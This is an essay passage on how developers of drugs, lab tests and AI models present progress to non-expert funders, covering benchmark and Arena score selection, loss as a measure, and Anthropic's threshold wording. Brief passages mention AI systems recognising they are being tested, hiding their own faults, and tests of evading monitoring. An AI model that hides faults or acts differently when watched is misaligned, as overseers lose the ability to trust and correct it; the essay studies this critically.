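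Early-stage firms moved 61 per cent of their candidates into the second phase within two years, compared with 45 per cent for established firms. They then moved only 14 per cent of these into the third phase within three years, compared with 35 per cent for established firms. In second-phase trials, tumours shrank in 6 per cent of patients treated by early-stage firms and 12 per cent of those treated by established firms. The contrast was sharpest for early-stage firms with at least $30 million in cash.

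| | Established firms | Early-stage firms, less cash | Early-stage firms, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in the first phase | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered the second phase within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, entered the third phase within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

Guedj and Scharfstein explain this by what managers stand to lose. A manager at a large firm can drop a weak drug and work on another, but dropping a small firm's only drug may close the company. In their model, the manager continues if

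p × X − I + b ≥ A

where p is the chance that the second-phase trial succeeds, X is the drug's value if it does, I is the cost of the trial, b is the manager's private benefit from keeping the project alive, and A is what the drug would fetch if the firm gave it up. Shareholders would want the manager to leave out b. Suppose success is worth $200 million, the drug is otherwise worthless, and the trial costs $23.5 million, which is the average in an earlier study of large firms. Shareholders would want to continue if the chance of success was at least 12 per cent. A manager with a private benefit of $10 million would continue at 7 per cent.

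Guedj and Scharfstein did not study what the firms told their shareholders. But an investor who cannot interpret trial results may well assume that a drug entering the second phase did well in the first, so a firm that advances a poor drug can overstate its progress without making a false statement. The data also do not show whether managers advanced poor drugs out of self-interest or sincere error. Guedj and Scharfstein note that b could also measure how far managers overestimate their drug, and that reasonable people often disagree about what a trial shows.

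Controlling for novelty and market size hardly changed the result, so small firms' lower chance of success does not seem to come from attempting more original drugs or aiming at larger markets. Their candidates were also about as novel as those of established firms. The drugs that early-stage firms did launch sold less, averaging $13 million in first-year sales against $100 million for established firms, although this comparison includes only seven launches by early-stage firms.

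Experience is harder to rule out as an explanation. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira found some evidence that drugs were more likely to complete the second phase when the firm had extensive experience with that type of treatment. They also found that drugs developed in an alliance, particularly with a large firm, succeeded more often in later trials. Guedj and Scharfstein think small firms fail more often because they bring worse candidates into the second phase, not because they run the trials badly. Having an expert partner did not seem to make these firms more selective, since early-stage firms with alliances advanced about as many drugs from the first phase as those without.

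Lax selection is probably not the whole explanation. If the small firms had started with equally good candidates and merely been less strict about which to advance, at least as large a share of their candidates should have reached the third phase. Only 8 of 96 did (8 per cent), compared with 22 of 139 (16 per cent) at the established firms. Chance could account for some of this gap. The rest probably arose because the small firms had worse drugs to begin with, ran their trials less well or could not afford the third phase. According to *A Breath of Fresh Air*, a 2009 study of more than 3,000 drug projects, firms also choose which compounds to test for commercial reasons, so comparing success rates without correcting for that choice can be misleading.

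The most useful result for funders is that firms behaved differently depending on how much cash they had. Firms with little cash had to persuade someone to pay for the next trial, and they decided whether to start it almost as established firms did. Firms with plenty could continue without persuading anyone. This supports funding research in stages, although the firms with more cash may have differed in other ways, such as having raised the money during a boom, when investors were less demanding.

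### When the penalty comes too late

Competition and reputation probably discourage overstatement by a developer who returns to the same funders every year with results they can check. A developer caught inflating its results will struggle to raise money again, its rivals have a strong incentive to expose it, and most scientists care what their colleagues think of them. These pressures are much weaker when the developer may not survive the year without more money.

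In November 2013 Theranos had $15 million in cash and was spending up to $2 million a week, which left it about two months. An honest account of the technology might have finished the company, so concern for its later reputation gave Holmes and Balwani little reason to be candid. The SEC brought charges in March 2018, more than four years after the company's late-2013 fundraising began, and the trials started in late 2021. The court eventually ordered $452 million in restitution, but the order did not ensure that the money was still available to repay.

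Suppose a founder values success at 100 and an ordinary failure at 0. Without new money the company closes. If the founder overstates its progress, the money arrives and there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology soon works and nobody ever learns of the lie. Otherwise the founder pays a penalty. Overstating is worthwhile if

0.2 × 100 > 0.8 × penalty

so an immediate penalty of more than 25 would deter it. If the penalty comes five years later and the founder discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, it has to exceed 40. If only half of the failures ever come to light as lies, it has to exceed 80.

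This calculation assumes that the founder knows the claim is false. The threat of disgrace does little to deter a developer like Richter, who sincerely expects the evidence to prove him right.

A developer's reputation also protects funders only if they know about it. Pfizer had lost interest in Theranos five years before the investors in the criminal case bought their shares, and nobody told them. Argentina had physicists who could have corrected Perón, but he did not trust them. At Livermore, the objector was the first to suffer. Woodruff said he was forced out of his post and demoted to entry-level status after making his allegations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*. The university did not promise him a suitable job until October 1987, two years after he resigned.

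Competition can produce overstatement even when every developer is honest. Imagine five teams whose projects will each take ten years. Each team makes a sincere estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between five and fifteen years. A funder who picks the team with the shortest estimate will, on average, expect to wait 6.7 years. With twenty teams, the shortest estimate will average 5.5 years. The funder can correct for this by adding a few years to the winning estimate, and more when it has chosen from more teams, even if it trusts the developers.

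## Benchmarks and demonstrations as evidence for non-experts

A funder who compares estimates from twenty teams at least knows there were twenty, but investors who see one excellent test score from an AI company may not know how many models the company tested or how many other tests it tried.

Investors rely on scores because they can interpret little else. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and anyone can see that 98 per cent is higher than 88. A demonstration is even easier to follow, since the investor only has to watch the system work. The developer usually chooses which benchmarks and demonstrations to present, because nobody else has the model before its release. Investors can infer little from one missing score, because there are far more benchmarks than any developer reports. This weakens the unraveling argument, under which investors should treat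 a missing score as bad news.

### The choices behind a score

The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model released in September 2026, is a useful example because its notes disclose many of the company's choices. The opening paragraph reports 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model performs in unfamiliar environments, and 100 per cent on a test of exploiting software flaws. The tables further down include tests on which Astra did worse than its rivals, such as a broad index on which it scored 61.2, against 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

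The choice of test can decide which company appears to lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on this index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering, so each company could truthfully claim to be ahead.

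Developers also replace their tests over time. Understanding AI traces the scores on MMLU, an exam that models once found hard, from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 per cent legitimately, and companies have stopped reporting the result. It is reasonable to drop a test that no longer separates good models from better ones, but scores on its replacement usually start low, so an investor who sees only the current tests will keep seeing rapid improvement. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, was built from questions that AI could not yet answer (University of Sydney, 2026). OpenAI's o1 scored 8 per cent when the exam came out in early 2025, which left later models plenty of room to improve.

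A score also depends on how the developer ran the model. OpenAI reported Astra's best result across all levels of effort, roughly how much computing the model uses on an answer. A customer who chooses a cheaper setting may get worse results. OpenAI also warned that the versions it tested might behave slightly differently from the one in ChatGPT.

The number of attempts can matter even more. On a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0 per cent of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 55.9 to 68.7 per cent. If each of Sol's attempts had been an independent draw, four of them would have solved

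1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ = 96 per cent

of the tasks. The much smaller rise suggests that Sol failed repeatedly on the same tasks, which an investor who saw only one of the two figures could not have known.

Developers also choose how to compare their models with rivals. The launch page sets Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 beside 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ran Astra with its own surrounding software, which changed two settings to match real use more closely. A reader cannot tell from the two scores how much the settings contributed, although the head of the foundation behind the test called the result a step change. The page gives no ARC-AGI-3 score for Anthropic's newer model, Fable 5.1, which might mean that nobody had run the test, that the result was not comparable, or that OpenAI preferred not to show it.

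Demonstrations give the developer even more freedom than benchmarks to choose what to show. A recording shows only that the system did the task once. If a system succeeds one time in five, a developer who records ten attempts has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one success to show. OpenAI noted that its clips were edited excerpts but gave the full running times. If the system is really doing the work, which it was not at Theranos, an investor can learn more by bringing a task the developer has not seen and watching the first attempt.

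### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena was for some time the best-known ranking of AI models. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores, and a model gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 per cent of the votes between them.

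*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million contests between models on the website Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It also used contests collected from the site between January and March 2025 to identify models that companies were testing under false names. It found 27 private models from Meta, tested shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Private testing let a company try many versions and publish only the best score.

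Choosing the best-scoring of several versions raises the reported score even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of one model without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 21 points. If these were the usual 95 per cent margins, the standard error of each score was roughly 11 points, and a 17-point gap between identical models would be quite ordinary.

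If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of several equal variants will score on average

expected best = true score + c × standard error

where c depends only on the number of variants. It is 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. For variants with a true score of 1,200 and a standard error of 11, the averages are:

| Variants tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
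| 2 | 1,206 |
| 5 | 1,213 |
| 10 | 1,217 |
| 27 | 1,222 |

The company would gain 22 points without improving anything. That gain corresponds to only about 53 per cent of votes against an equal model, but it can move a model several places up a crowded ranking. An investor who knew the number of variants could subtract the expected gain.

Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring of ten will appear about 35 points above the average variant. If the Arena scored it again with fresh votes, that lead would fall to about 27 points, because the other 8 came from luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Their simulations are less helpful because the reported gains are inconsistent, at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from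 twenty in another.

LM Arena, which runs the ranking, disputed the study, saying that it contained errors, that all developers were welcome to submit more models, and that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because outsiders could not try them. Several of the researchers had an interest too, as they acknowledged, because they worked at Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticised.

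The operator's reply partly answers the charge that private testing was unfair to other developers, at least if they all knew about it. It does not help an investor much, because if every company reported the best of 27 variants, every score would be too high. Choosing the better of two models before release is reasonable, but the winner may be better only at pleasing Arena voters. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a similar test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. The ranked model was also not necessarily the one customers could use. Meta's Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the model it released.

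### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

Developers sometimes help create the benchmarks used to test their own models. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems that would challenge professional mathematicians. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until around the time of that announcement. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for it had not known about the funding.

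Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged in January 2025 that the group should have been more open. OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and its agreement with Epoch had prevented Epoch from disclosing this earlier. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the material, and that Epoch was withholding some problems from OpenAI to check the results itself.

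None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but a developer that can see the answers could benefit without training on them, for instance by using them to decide which version of a model to present. Outsiders could not check the promise. The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That version was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the test conditions also differed, so the lower score is not evidence of cheating either. But an investor who expected the released product to score 25 per cent would have greatly overestimated it.

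The dispute matters less for recent results. On OpenAI's launch page, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8 per cent on the hardest tier, which OpenAI's access to problems cannot explain. The same page also reports a result that could not have come from an answer key. For more than a decade, the best proven result on gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. A mathematician had recently lowered that limit to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. An investor can see that 186 is smaller than 240, and mathematicians can check the proof, but the investor still doesn't know how many other problems Astra tried and failed to solve.

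### What honest scores leave out

Even a benchmark score that nobody has manipulated may not show whether a system can do work that customers will pay for, which is usually what an investor wants to know. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are at work. Benchmarks often compare new models with older ones rather than with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

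Epoch therefore tried models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026 the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65 per cent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that in November none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent, although they were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

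Epoch's trial is one small organisation's work, graded by its own staff, and another employer might rank the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields they considered valuable, including chip design, finance and law. An investor in a legal software company would learn more from the results on the legal tasks than from either overall ranking. Still, Epoch's trial shows that models tied on a respected index can differ by 17 points in a particular job.

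Reliability is also easy to miss, and it matters a great deal to an investor in a product that works unattended. If a system gets each step of a job right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time. The same system would look nearly perfect on a benchmark that counts a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. That score might suit a mathematician, who can discard three bad proofs, but not a bank making payments.

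### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that does not depend on a list of test questions. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare how well their language models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. Developers then improve a model's behaviour with further training, much of it reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

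A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is

loss = −average of ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A lower figure means better prediction. On text from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The model that began to produce major results in mathematics was at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

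Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) summarises the case for perplexity as a measure. It covers many abilities in a single number, does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It can also warn of abilities nobody has thought to test. These would be advantages for funders too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the company's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

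The value of that acceleration to a shareholder is much less clear. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The loss of OpenAI's models also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An investor who watched only this number would have thought research had stalled, even though reinforcement learning was making the models far more capable.

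Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made much the same objection in December, in a reply that included Anthropic's loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports numbers from the reply that illustrate the point well. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

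| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to show the least a model can do, but not the most.

Comparing loss between companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80, a model that splits it into 100 tokens has an average loss per token of 0.80, while one that splits it into 125 has 0.64. Experts can correct for this, but the two companies also measured loss on different text. Anthropic's published figures run from 0.313 down to 0.225, and an investor who compared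 them directly with OpenAI's would wrongly conclude that Anthropic was far ahead.

Kaplan's second objection was that a developer facing a limit could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to itself. It could change how it ends pretraining, for example, and recover the lost performance later. Customers do not pay for low loss, so they would not notice. Making a finished model score worse on a capability index is harder, because the developer must either make its product worse or lie. A company raising money would be tempted to make its loss look better, and might do so by choosing text that its model can easily predict.

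The third objection was that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, and misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan called this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

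Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Most of these numbers would still come from the developer, often for models that nobody else had used. So Kaplan also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies and check the numbers.

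## Progress that developers withhold or understate

Some developers gain by looking less advanced than they are. Kaplan, for example, worried that developers facing a limit on loss would make their models look worse than they were. Most funders worry instead that developers will exaggerate progress, usually with reason, because good news brings in money. But a funder who has learned to discount every optimistic claim will find it harder to notice when a developer understates progress.

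Suppose a team's battery cells reach 1,000 charges in March. The team withholds the result if it tells the funder nothing, and delays it if it waits until September. It understates the result if it reports in March that the cells last "more than 600 charges", which is true but will lead the funder to underestimate the battery. If the team reports that no cell has got past 600, it is lying. Withholding, delay and understatement can all be innocent. The team may want to repeat the test before telling anyone, and the contract may not entitle the funder to hear sooner. They become deceptive when the team intends the funder to believe something false.

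A developer can also choose not to measure how fast its models are improving, and then truthfully tell its funder that it has no figures. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to classify the ways AI firms can manage evidence about risk. Firms can control who sees the evidence, shape how far people trust it, avoid acknowledging it, or influence which research gets done.

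Hidden good news also undermines the unraveling argument, which assumes that the funder knows what the developer wants it to believe. In the earlier example, projects are worth 0, 50 or 100, and developers can prove their results. Suppose that half of all developers want a high valuation and half want a low one, and that the funder can't tell which are which. Those who want a high valuation hide a 0, and those who want a low one hide a 100. If a developer stays silent, the project is as likely to be worth 100 as 0, so the funder values it at 50, the same as it would have guessed before anyone spoke. Being more sceptical doesn't help, because the funder doesn't know whether to adjust its valuation up or down.

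### Reasons to look less advanced

Developers probably withhold progress most often to protect a lead over competitors. Even a hint can help a rival. In the earlier example of ten candidate materials, a rival who learned that the working one was among a particular five would need 3 tests on average instead of 5.5. The first team's investors would want it to keep that hint quiet, so the funder and the developer may well agree in this case. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which removed most of the evidence that the outside evaluators had found most informative. But a developer could give this reason for withholding almost any detail of its work, and a non-expert cannot tell which details would really help a rival.

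A developer may also be reluctant to declare a milestone that triggers a rule or gives someone else a right. OpenAI, for example, would have had a reason never to declare AGI if its contract with Microsoft had given Microsoft extra rights at that point, although their old contract actually rewarded OpenAI for declaring it early. The best defence of such reluctance is that people write thresholds in advance and sometimes catch something harmless. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to rewrite or sidestep a threshold when that happens, but would still prefer them to honour it, because a company in a hurry to release a model will easily persuade itself that the threshold should not count.

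Some developers hide progress to be free of the funder's control. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut off the money, according to AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Keeping early good news from a funder who cannot judge it can be reasonable, since such a funder may demand a product or announce a breakthrough too soon. If Richter had withheld his first Geiger counter readings until he had checked them, Perón would have avoided much embarrassment. But the funder has not agreed to this protection, and a developer can use it to excuse almost any silence. Developers are also more tempted to withhold progress as they come to need the funder less. An AI company that can pay for research by selling its older models has less reason to tell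 investors about its newest one.

The last motive is to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite could slow neutrons in a nuclear reactor without absorbing too many of them. German physicists, whose own measurement had shown too much absorption, relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them, but publishing the American result could only have helped them. A funder who cares about the danger would want such a result kept secret, and might even prefer not to be told about it.

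### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of very capable AI. In November 2018, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. He feared that work meant to clear up basic confusions about AI might also help others build more powerful systems before anyone could make them safe. He also thought that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each idea was safe to publish.

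The announcement came shortly before MIRI's annual fundraiser. Donors could read a general description of the new research, and MIRI still published some of its other work. But they had to trust that the unpublished research was producing results, that those results were dangerous enough to hide, and that MIRI would notice and admit it if the work failed. Few donors could have judged the results themselves, so they mostly lost the opinions of outside researchers who could have.

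They also lost the information in MIRI's silence. Suppose a donor initially gave the programme a 20 per cent chance of going well. If successful programmes usually published something within two years, say 80 per cent of the time, and failing ones published nothing, two years of silence would have cut the donor's estimate to about 5 per cent:

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

Under a policy of not publishing in either case, the estimate would have stayed at 20 per cent however long the donor waited.

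MIRI reported in December 2020 that the research had made limited progress and that its leaders were looking for more promising approaches. So for two years the policy had mainly kept donors from seeing that the research was not succeeding. This seems to have been unintended, and MIRI deserves credit for reporting the result. The policy may still have been justified, because the research could have been dangerous if it had succeeded. But MIRI could have kept the ideas secret and still told donors more often how the work was going. A yearly statement of whether its researchers were more or less hopeful than before would have revealed very little.

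### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The amount of progress Anthropic reported in August 2026 mattered because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, two years of progress at the earlier pace happen in one year. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computers, accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic regards the threshold as an early warning rather than a sign that the danger has arrived.

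*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models. Zinner traces the company's later statements in the documents for its planned share sale.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report, covering the period to 15 July | AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
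| August | Private version of the same report | The central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| 26 October | Share-sale filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed such an acceleration in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
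| 9 November | Technical description of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read both versions of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

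Anthropic has a good case that it was honestly uncertain. Its best estimate was below 2, and it suspected the true figure was lower. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, which is relevant to the second part of the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Anthropic also showed METR the private wording and let it publish the criticism, which a company trying to conceal something would be unlikely to do.

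The other reading is that Anthropic rounded in its own favour. No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 46 per cent. Anthropic suspected that the estimate was too high, but even if its best guess were 1.8, the chance would be about 25 per cent. Only readers of the private version learned that there was such a chance. The company might have removed the indicators themselves to protect commercial secrets, but it is much harder to see how the word "plausible" would have helped a rival.

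Anthropic had some reason to prefer a figure below 2. Its policy called for several measures to be in place by the time it met the threshold: ambitious security projects, complete logs of important development work, deeper tests of its models' behaviour and better attempts to defeat its own safeguards. Mowshowitz thought in August that the company was not close to completing all of this. However, the policy did not require it to stop research, so the motive was weaker than under a rule that did. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The review criticised the report's argument and did not allege hidden acceleration, but it does suggest that Anthropic's public reports leaned towards reassurance.

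On this evidence, the August sentence was an understatement, not a lie. Honest uncertainty explains why Anthropic did not declare the threshold met, but not why the public version left out that uncertainty. "Favourable rounding" seems to me the right phrase unless someone can show another reason for the omission.

The statement of 10 November does not settle the matter, because Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that expectations matter here because the available measurements lag behind the research, so a company that waited for them would act too late. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so a prospective shareholder could read its conclusion but not assess the forecast behind it. Four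 days before the statement, Cotra (2026) had concluded from METR's findings about October, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation or see the redacted evidence.

A non-expert could also misjudge what a factor of 2 means. It refers to the progress of the models, and Cotra argues that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast to produce it. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside bigger training runs, so their discovery has to speed up by perhaps 2 to 3 times. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, then

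speed-up in discovery = √(speed-up in labour × speed-up in computing)

With no extra computing, labour has to speed up 4 to 9 times (the square of 2 to 3). Cotra's final guess is about 10 times, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. These estimates depend on a very simple model, but an investor would have been far off if they took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that staff were getting a bit more done each day.

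The August report also disclosed Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic did not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of diagnosing problems from the company's own research, it scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 for Mythos 5. Anthropic published both results, but a company that wanted its progress to look slower could have published only the first. Outsiders who follow only released models will also tend to underestimate progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises its estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when it includes recent internal models.

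People inside the companies had been saying openly that progress was getting faster, so Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings surprised anyone. But insiders could easily say this whether or not it was true, and the industry had a reputation for hype, so outsiders had reason to discount it.

### The argument over secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that companies will be tempted to hide AGI, which Kokotajlo defines as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo guesses that companies already announce frontier capabilities three to nine months after they first appear, and expects the leaders of an AGI project to extend this delay while they use the system to build better ones. They would fear public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down.

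Kokotajlo's first objection is that secrecy would leave only a few dozen people to check whether the system was trustworthy. Some faults might lead an AI system to hide them, and one such fault in a very capable system could be catastrophic. A small team in a hurry would probably miss some. The president might know about the project but, like Perón, would lack the expertise to assess the evidence of safety, and would hesitate to bring in many experts because each one could leak.

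The second objection is that even a trustworthy system would give the few people controlling it unprecedented power, which they might use to protect themselves.

Kokotajlo used to believe that openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that hostile governments will find out through spying, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. He therefore proposes that companies publish their best internal scores once their systems reach an agreed level, let at least ten thousand outside researchers study the models, and publish their case for believing the models are safe. The companies would not release the models' weights, which someone would need to run a copy. Kokotajlo is not confident in these conclusions, and is less confident in the specific proposals.

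Models of technology races support the older view under some conditions. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes rivals who can move faster by neglecting safety, at the risk of a disaster that would affect them all. It compares races in which rivals know nobody's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. When capabilities are public, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close may neglect safety to win.

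Suppose that neglecting safety saves six months. If two teams learn that they are two years apart, the follower cannot catch up by neglecting safety and the leader has no need to neglect it. If they are a month apart, either could win by being careless. The temptation depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. If a month's lead raises that chance from 50 to 90 per cent, the pressure is intense, but if it raises it only to 52 per cent, carelessness gains little. Armstrong and colleagues found in 2016 that public knowledge made races more dangerous than private knowledge. In the later model, this holds only when the race is highly decisive, and public knowledge makes everyone better off in less decisive races.

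The disagreement is partly about whether the first company to automate its research would pull away from everyone else, or whether competitors could copy each advance within months. The race is decisive only in the first case, where news of a close contest could be harmful. Kokotajlo also claims that rivals would barely change their efforts in response to the news, which would remove most of the danger in publishing it. The race model also leaves out what Kokotajlo values most, the outsiders who might find a fault that the developer had missed.

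Both sides of the argument concern what a system can do, and a company can often reveal that without explaining how it built the system. A rival that learns something works does also learn where to direct its own research. Still, being able to disclose a capability without the method weakens the case for hiding the capability altogether to protect the method.

### What hidden good news costs a funder

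A funder who does not hear good news may abandon a project that deserves more money. In the earlier example of a project worth $1 billion, a funder who thinks the chance of success is 10 per cent will stop, even if the developer has a finding that raises the chance to 30 per cent and makes continuing worth $150 million. If the rights then return to the developer, it can take the project to someone else. Shareholders run a similar risk if they sell before the company reveals a breakthrough.

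Funders may also plan for slower progress than is actually occurring. Almost four months passed between the end of the period covered by Anthropic's August report and its announcement that it had met its threshold. If research was moving at twice the old pace, those months brought nearly eight months' worth of progress. A philanthropist funding AI safety work on a plan based on the old pace would have lost about four months without knowing it. For shareholders, faster progress improves the outlook for sales but raises the risk of an accident or new regulation, so they cannot assume that a company hiding it is hiding good news.

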